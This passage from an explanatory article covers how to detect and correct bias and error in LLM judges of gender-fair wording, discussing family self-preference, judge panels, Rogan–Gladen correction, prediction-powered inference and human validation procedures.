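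The other judges in that test provide a rough check. If GPT-4o had been unusually lenient towards GPT-4, its neutral labels should have been wrong more often than those of the Qwen and Mistral judges. GPT-4o's neutral labels were correct about 81% of the time, at the top of the range for most of the judges tested. This is some evidence against a strong family bias. The Italian classifier missed slightly more gendered sentences than GPT-4o, but it isn't independent evidence because GPT-3.5 wrote its training sentences.

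An older German result looks like an error shared within one model family. In *Building Bridges* (2024), a study of gender-fair translation into German, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each recognised only 11.5% of the neutral forms. The published percentages would fit a test with just 26 neutral forms, of which each model found three, but they don't show whether both found the same three. A judge that misses neutral forms also makes every model it evaluates look less gender-fair, including models from its own family, so this error would not favour that family.

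### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers need several judges, several evaluated models and human labels for every text to separate these explanations. The table shows why with invented figures for two model families, A and B. Each percentage is the share of gendered texts that a judge wrongly labels neutral.

| What is going on | Judge A on A's texts | Judge A on B's texts | Judge B on A's texts | Judge B on B's texts |
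|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A is lenient | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| A's texts are harder to label | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Each judge favours its own family | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Both judges share an error | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A researcher with only judge A cannot tell the second row from the third, which is the difficulty with the GENDEROUS result. With both judges, the researcher can subtract judge B's gap between the two sets of texts from judge A's. The result is 40 points if each judge favours its own family and zero in the other three rows. The shared error in the last row does not change the result and is visible only because humans have labelled the texts.

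Suppose GPT models write "i cittadini" more often than other models do, and only GPT judges take it to be neutral. The figures would then look like the third row, even though the judges apply the same wrong rule to everyone. To check for this, researchers could compare sentences by different authors that contain the same gendered phrase. If GPT judges miss "i cittadini" just as often in a sentence by Claude or by a human translator, the cause is an error that GPT writers and judges share. Researchers could also have another model rephrase the rest of the sentence and leave the gendered phrase unchanged. If the judge then starts to catch the phrase, the familiar style probably caused it to miss the phrase before.

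A good experiment would include at least two models from each family, so that self-preference and family bias can be measured separately. Every judge would get the same written rule, and at least two people would label each text without knowing its source. The number of gendered texts matters more than the total number of texts. By a standard calculation, detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30% takes about 300 gendered texts in each group. Comparing gaps between judges may take more.

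The published GENDEROUS data would be an easy place to start, because the translations already have human labels. Someone could add judges from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba in an afternoon. Almost none of the Greek, German and Spanish translations are neutral, so they can be used to test whether a judge mistakes masculine forms for neutral ones, but not whether it recognises neutral forms.

### Using another family's judge, or a panel

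Until someone runs that experiment, anyone comparing models would be sensible to use a judge from a different family. This rules out self-preference and should remove most family bias, but it cannot guarantee independence, because developers train models on each other's outputs. For example, Piergentili and colleagues tested a Qwen judge that had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, so it arguably belongs to both families.

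Switching to a judge from another family can also reduce accuracy. With the best prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B was ten percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o on Italian, a larger difference than most of the family effects reported above. GPT-4o might still have been the better choice for measuring how gender-fair a single GPT chatbot is. In a comparison between that chatbot and a competitor, however, a small bias towards one of them can matter more than a larger error that affects both equally.

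When a panel combines judges from several model families, their preferences for their own families partly cancel out. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend such a panel when no human annotation is available. In the captioning study, InternVL2.5 scored its own captions about three standard deviations above the average judge, while a panel of five models that included InternVL2.5 scored them only 0.34 standard deviations above. The panel agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did on one test set and slightly less well on another.

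Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced four-family panel with one that included a judge related to one of the two competitors. Family bias doesn't explain all of this, since just removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes. They advise against letting any evaluated model's family dominate the panel.

Weighting the judges unequally can undo that balance. The *CAREBench* panel has three judges, but Claude Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the weight because this weighting agreed best with human annotators. Claude models had the lowest failure rates. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed Opus from the panel, Opus's failure rate remained relatively low.

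Shared errors can survive both precautions. Suppose three judges each mislabel 20% of sentences. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10%. If half of each judge's errors fall on sentences that all three get wrong, the majority is wrong on 13%, and if all of them do, the panel is no better than one judge. A standard formula expresses this as a number of effective judges:

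effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is two. Awuni and colleagues cite Kohli's 2026 paper *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

Nobody has measured this correlation for gendered wording across families. The two GPT judges that labelled South Tyrolean German made mostly the same errors, but they came from one company. Some errors do differ between families. For example, GPT-4o often accepted unwarranted gendering in Italian that a Qwen judge caught. A panel could help with errors like that, but not if every member had learned that "i cittadini" means everyone. Stating in the prompt that the form counts as masculine would probably reduce that error more than adding another judge. Human labels on a random sample, including sentences on which the panel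 was unanimous, would show whether the change had worked.

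## How can a score be corrected for the judge's mistakes?

If people label a sample of the texts, a researcher can estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and then correct its score. Epidemiologists have done this with imperfect medical tests since the 1970s. The arithmetic is simple, but getting error rates that fit the texts in question is harder.

When there are only two labels, two figures describe the judge's mistakes. They are the recall for each label, under the names that epidemiologists use:

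- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly neutral texts that the judge labels neutral.
- *Specificity* is the share of truly gendered texts that the judge labels gendered.

"Truly" here means according to the human reference labels. The judge's observed neutral rate combines the neutral texts it recognised with the gendered texts it mistook for neutral:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

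If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.80, a chatbot that never writes neutrally would score 20%, and one that always does would score 96%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge generally overstates low rates and understates high ones. With these figures, the judge would overstate true rates below 83% and understate those above it.

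Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Rogan and Gladen (1978), who in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* applied it to tests for disease:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

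The correction can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed neutral rate | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Calculation | 0.40 / 0.76 | 0.47 / 0.86 |
| Corrected neutral rate | 0.526 | 0.547 |

Model A scores higher only because the judge mislabels 20% of Model A's gendered texts, compared with 10% of Model B's. This could happen if Model A's gendered texts often contain just one masculine participle, which is easy to miss.

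### Why each model and language needs its own error rates

If the researcher measured specificity once for both models and got 0.85, the corrected rates would be 0.556 for Model A and 0.519 for Model B. Model A would then lead by almost four points instead of three, so the correction would make the comparison worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data, where Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at spotting wrong answers from Gemma than from Qwen.

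Applying the same correction to two models can mislead even when the judge's error rates look similar for both. On mathematics questions, the judge's combined sensitivity and specificity did not clearly differ between the two models. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

In Piergentili and colleagues' Italian results, GPT-4o with the translation-only, phrases-first prompt rated 79% of GPT-4's translations as gender-neutral, compared with the experts' 69%. Its published accuracies on professional translations with that prompt imply a sensitivity of roughly 0.86 and a specificity of roughly 0.90. With those values, the formula raises the score from 79% to about 91%, further from the experts' figure. The judge's specificity on GPT-4's translations was 0.53, much lower than on the professional translations.

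In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) advise estimating error rates separately for each group if the rates may differ. For a judge of gendered wording, each group is one evaluated model in one language, because error rates also vary between languages. Comparing three chatbots in four languages therefore requires 12 sets of error rates.

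### How uncertain is a corrected rate?

The usual approximation for the variance of the corrected rate is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/g + t² × sens(1 − sens)/u] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of texts used to calculate it, and t is the corrected rate. The human-labelled sample contains g gendered texts and u neutral ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

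Suppose the judge labels 1,000 texts from each model in the invented example, and people label 100 neutral and 100 gendered texts per model. The margin of error is about 7 points for Model A and 5 for Model B. Model B leads by 2 points with a margin of about 9, which is too small a lead to distinguish from a tie. Even with unlimited judge labels, researchers would need about 2,300 human labels per model for the interval for the difference to exclude zero.

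The formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1, because it divides by their sum minus 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge labels gendered texts neutral as often as it labels neutral texts neutral. Its score is then the same whatever the true rate, so no correction can recover that rate. If they add up to 1.10 and half the texts are neutral, overestimating specificity by one percentage point raises the corrected rate by about five points.

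Qwen 2.5 72B came close to this in Italian with the translation-only, label-only prompt, where the two figures added up to 1.01. This correction would need hundreds of thousands of human labels to reach a margin of five points, so changing the prompt would be better.

The correction can also produce impossible rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, sensitivity was 0.871 and specificity 0.968, so the correction would turn any observed rate below 3.2% negative. A small negative result may be due to chance, but a large one suggests that the error rates do not hold for the texts being judged.

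In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants, and correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The margin of error was about 7 points, mostly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. Researchers would have the same problem with a chatbot that rarely writes neutrally, since many of the judge's "neutral" labels could be false. To find out, they would need many texts that humans had labelled as gendered.

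Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the human labels between gendered and neutral texts. For Model A, the rule gives about three gendered texts for every two neutral ones. They also adjust the interval for small samples, which is worth doing because *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly.

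### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. They measure the judge's average error on a random human-labelled sample and subtract it from the judge's score on the remaining texts:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the other texts − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

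Suppose the judge labels 60% of 5,000 texts neutral. In a random sample of 200 more texts from the same chatbot, it labels 122 neutral (61%) and people label 108 neutral (54%). The judge overstates the rate by 7 points, so the corrected rate is 53%. If the judge wrongly labelled 16 texts in the sample neutral and missed 2 neutral ones, the corrected rate has a margin of error of 4.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.9 points.

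A later version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ, for the judge's labels:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other texts − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original formula. Researchers choose λ to minimize the variance. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, so a poor judge harms the estimate much less than it would under Rogan–Gladen.

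In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. With two labels and the best λ, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be under their assumptions, including that the texts humans label are chosen at random.

Suppose that assumption fails because a researcher uses a human-labelled collection that is half neutral, while the chatbot writes neutrally only 20% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.80, the judge labels about 35% of the chatbot's answers neutral. The original prediction-powered formula corrects this to 27%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer, 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, but it works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets of texts, and the Italian example shows that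 they can differ greatly. A random sample of a chatbot's answers is easy to draw, so PPI++ is usually the better choice.

### How many human labels are enough?

The table gives the approximate number of human labels needed for a margin of error of five percentage points. It assumes that half the texts are neutral, that sensitivity and specificity are equal, and that the judge labels an unlimited number of texts.

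| Sensitivity and specificity | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 70 | 380 |
| 0.90 | 220 | 140 | 380 |
| 0.80 | 680 | 250 | 380 |
| 0.70 | 2,020 | 320 | 380 |
| 0.60 | 9,220 | 370 | 380 |

If a judge's accuracy is below about 0.85, averaging the human labels alone works better than using the judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on the human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

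Correction also saves fewer human labels when the evaluated model is very good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller. For gender-fair language, the equivalent case is a chatbot that writes neutrally more often than the judge labels correctly. If 95% of the chatbot's texts are neutral and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, PPI++ saves only about a quarter of the human labels.

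Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition and sets a minimum of 15. These numbers keep the statistical tests dependable but do not make the estimates precise. With the 0.90 judge in the table, 30 labels leave a margin of about 11 points. Arawjo gives a formula for what the judge adds:

effective number of human labels = m / (1 − r² × (1 − m/N))

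Here m is the number of human-labelled texts, N is the total number of texts, and r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With 200 human labels out of 5,000 texts and a correlation of 0.8, the estimate is as precise as one based on about 519 human labels. Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge if r² is below 0.2.

Scores need correcting even when the judge's agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, scores from a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 showed a statistically significant difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

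### Can the judge replace an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a judge could replace one of a study's annotators. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each text, whether that person or the judge agrees better with the remaining annotators.

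Suppose two annotators label "Die Kandidat:in" incoherent and the third labels it non-binary. If the judge labels it incoherent, the judge does better than the third annotator on that text. A tie counts in favour of both the judge and the annotator. The test lets the judge do slightly worse than a person because the judge is cheaper. With this allowance, the judge passes if it significantly outperforms at least half of the annotators.

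This test works best when the same people label every text, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed the need for this in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each text, replace one with the judge's label, and measure how agreement changes. By default, a judge passes if the test shows with statistical confidence that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 texts were often enough.

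A judge can pass either test and still give a wrong score. Suppose half the texts are neutral and each annotator mislabels 10% of them, erring equally often in both directions. The judge also mislabels 10%, but always by calling a gendered text neutral. It agrees with each annotator on 82% of texts, as often as two annotators agree with each other, but it overstates the neutral rate by 10 points. Neither test can detect mistakes the judge shares with the annotators, such as overlooking the same masculine participle.

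*METC* (2026), a study of software that classifies grammatical errors, reports a similar result. Two judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But in English, both judges rated the METC system slightly higher than its rival ERRANT, while professional annotators rated it slightly lower. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so this is weak evidence of bias, but human-level agreement was not enough to show which system was better.

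### A validation procedure for gendered wording

The first step is to write a rule that covers the disputed cases: generic masculines, paired forms, inclusive signs, compounds such as "Bürgerservice", pronouns such as "man", and sentences that are only partly neutral. The annotators and the judge should get the same rule and information, including the source text if there is one. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, for example, gave its expert annotator the codebook used in the judge's prompt.

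Researchers should test and improve the prompt on texts that are not used for validation. Arawjo warns that even informal changes made after looking at the validation labels can make the judge seem more accurate than it is. Once the prompt is final, researchers can draw a new sample for each evaluated model and language. About 200 texts per sample is a reasonable starting point, since this gives a margin of about four points with a 0.90 judge and PPI++.

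If one label is rare, a simple random sample may contain too few examples of it. Researchers can stratify by the judge's label, which means sampling separately from the texts it labelled neutral and those it labelled gendered. They then have to weight the results. Suppose the judge labels 500 texts neutral and 4,500 gendered, and people check 100 from each group:

| Judge's label | Texts | Truly neutral among the 100 checked | Estimated neutral texts |
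|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 500 | 80 | 400 |
| Gendered | 4,500 | 5 | 225 |

The corrected neutral rate is 625 out of 5,000, or 12.5%, compared with the judge's 10%. Sensitivity is 400 out of 625, or 64%, but without weighting it would appear to be 80 out of 85, or 94%. Agreement figures from a balanced sample have the same problem. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cautions that its balanced validation sample tests agreement more strictly than ordinary use would.

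Texts that the judge labeled differently in different runs, or on which two judges disagreed, can help improve the rule, but researchers should not add them to the validation sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that most prediction-powered methods assume earlier results do not influence which items people label, although some newer versions allow this.

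Two native speakers of each language should label every text independently, without seeing the judge's label or knowing which model wrote the text. They can then discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to decide. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural errors in chatbot answers, kept only the errors that all the human checkers accepted. That suits a clean test set, but dropping disputed texts would make a judge of gendered wording look too accurate. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) used two annotators to check a model's labels for exam questions. The model matched an annotator 79.5% of the time on average, but 89.5% of the time where the two annotators agreed.

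Researchers should then count the judge's errors for each label and run the judge several times on the sample. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a study of gender bias, four people labelled 100 stories and the researchers ran each judge four times. The standard deviation of each judge's accuracy was between one and three percentage points.

The published results should include:

- the written rule, the full prompt, the exact model version and its settings;
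- how the researchers chose the texts, and any weights they used;
- who the annotators were, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements;
- the table of human labels against judge labels for each evaluated model and language, with sensitivity and specificity;
- how much the labels changed between runs;
- the raw score, the corrected score, the correction method and the confidence interval.
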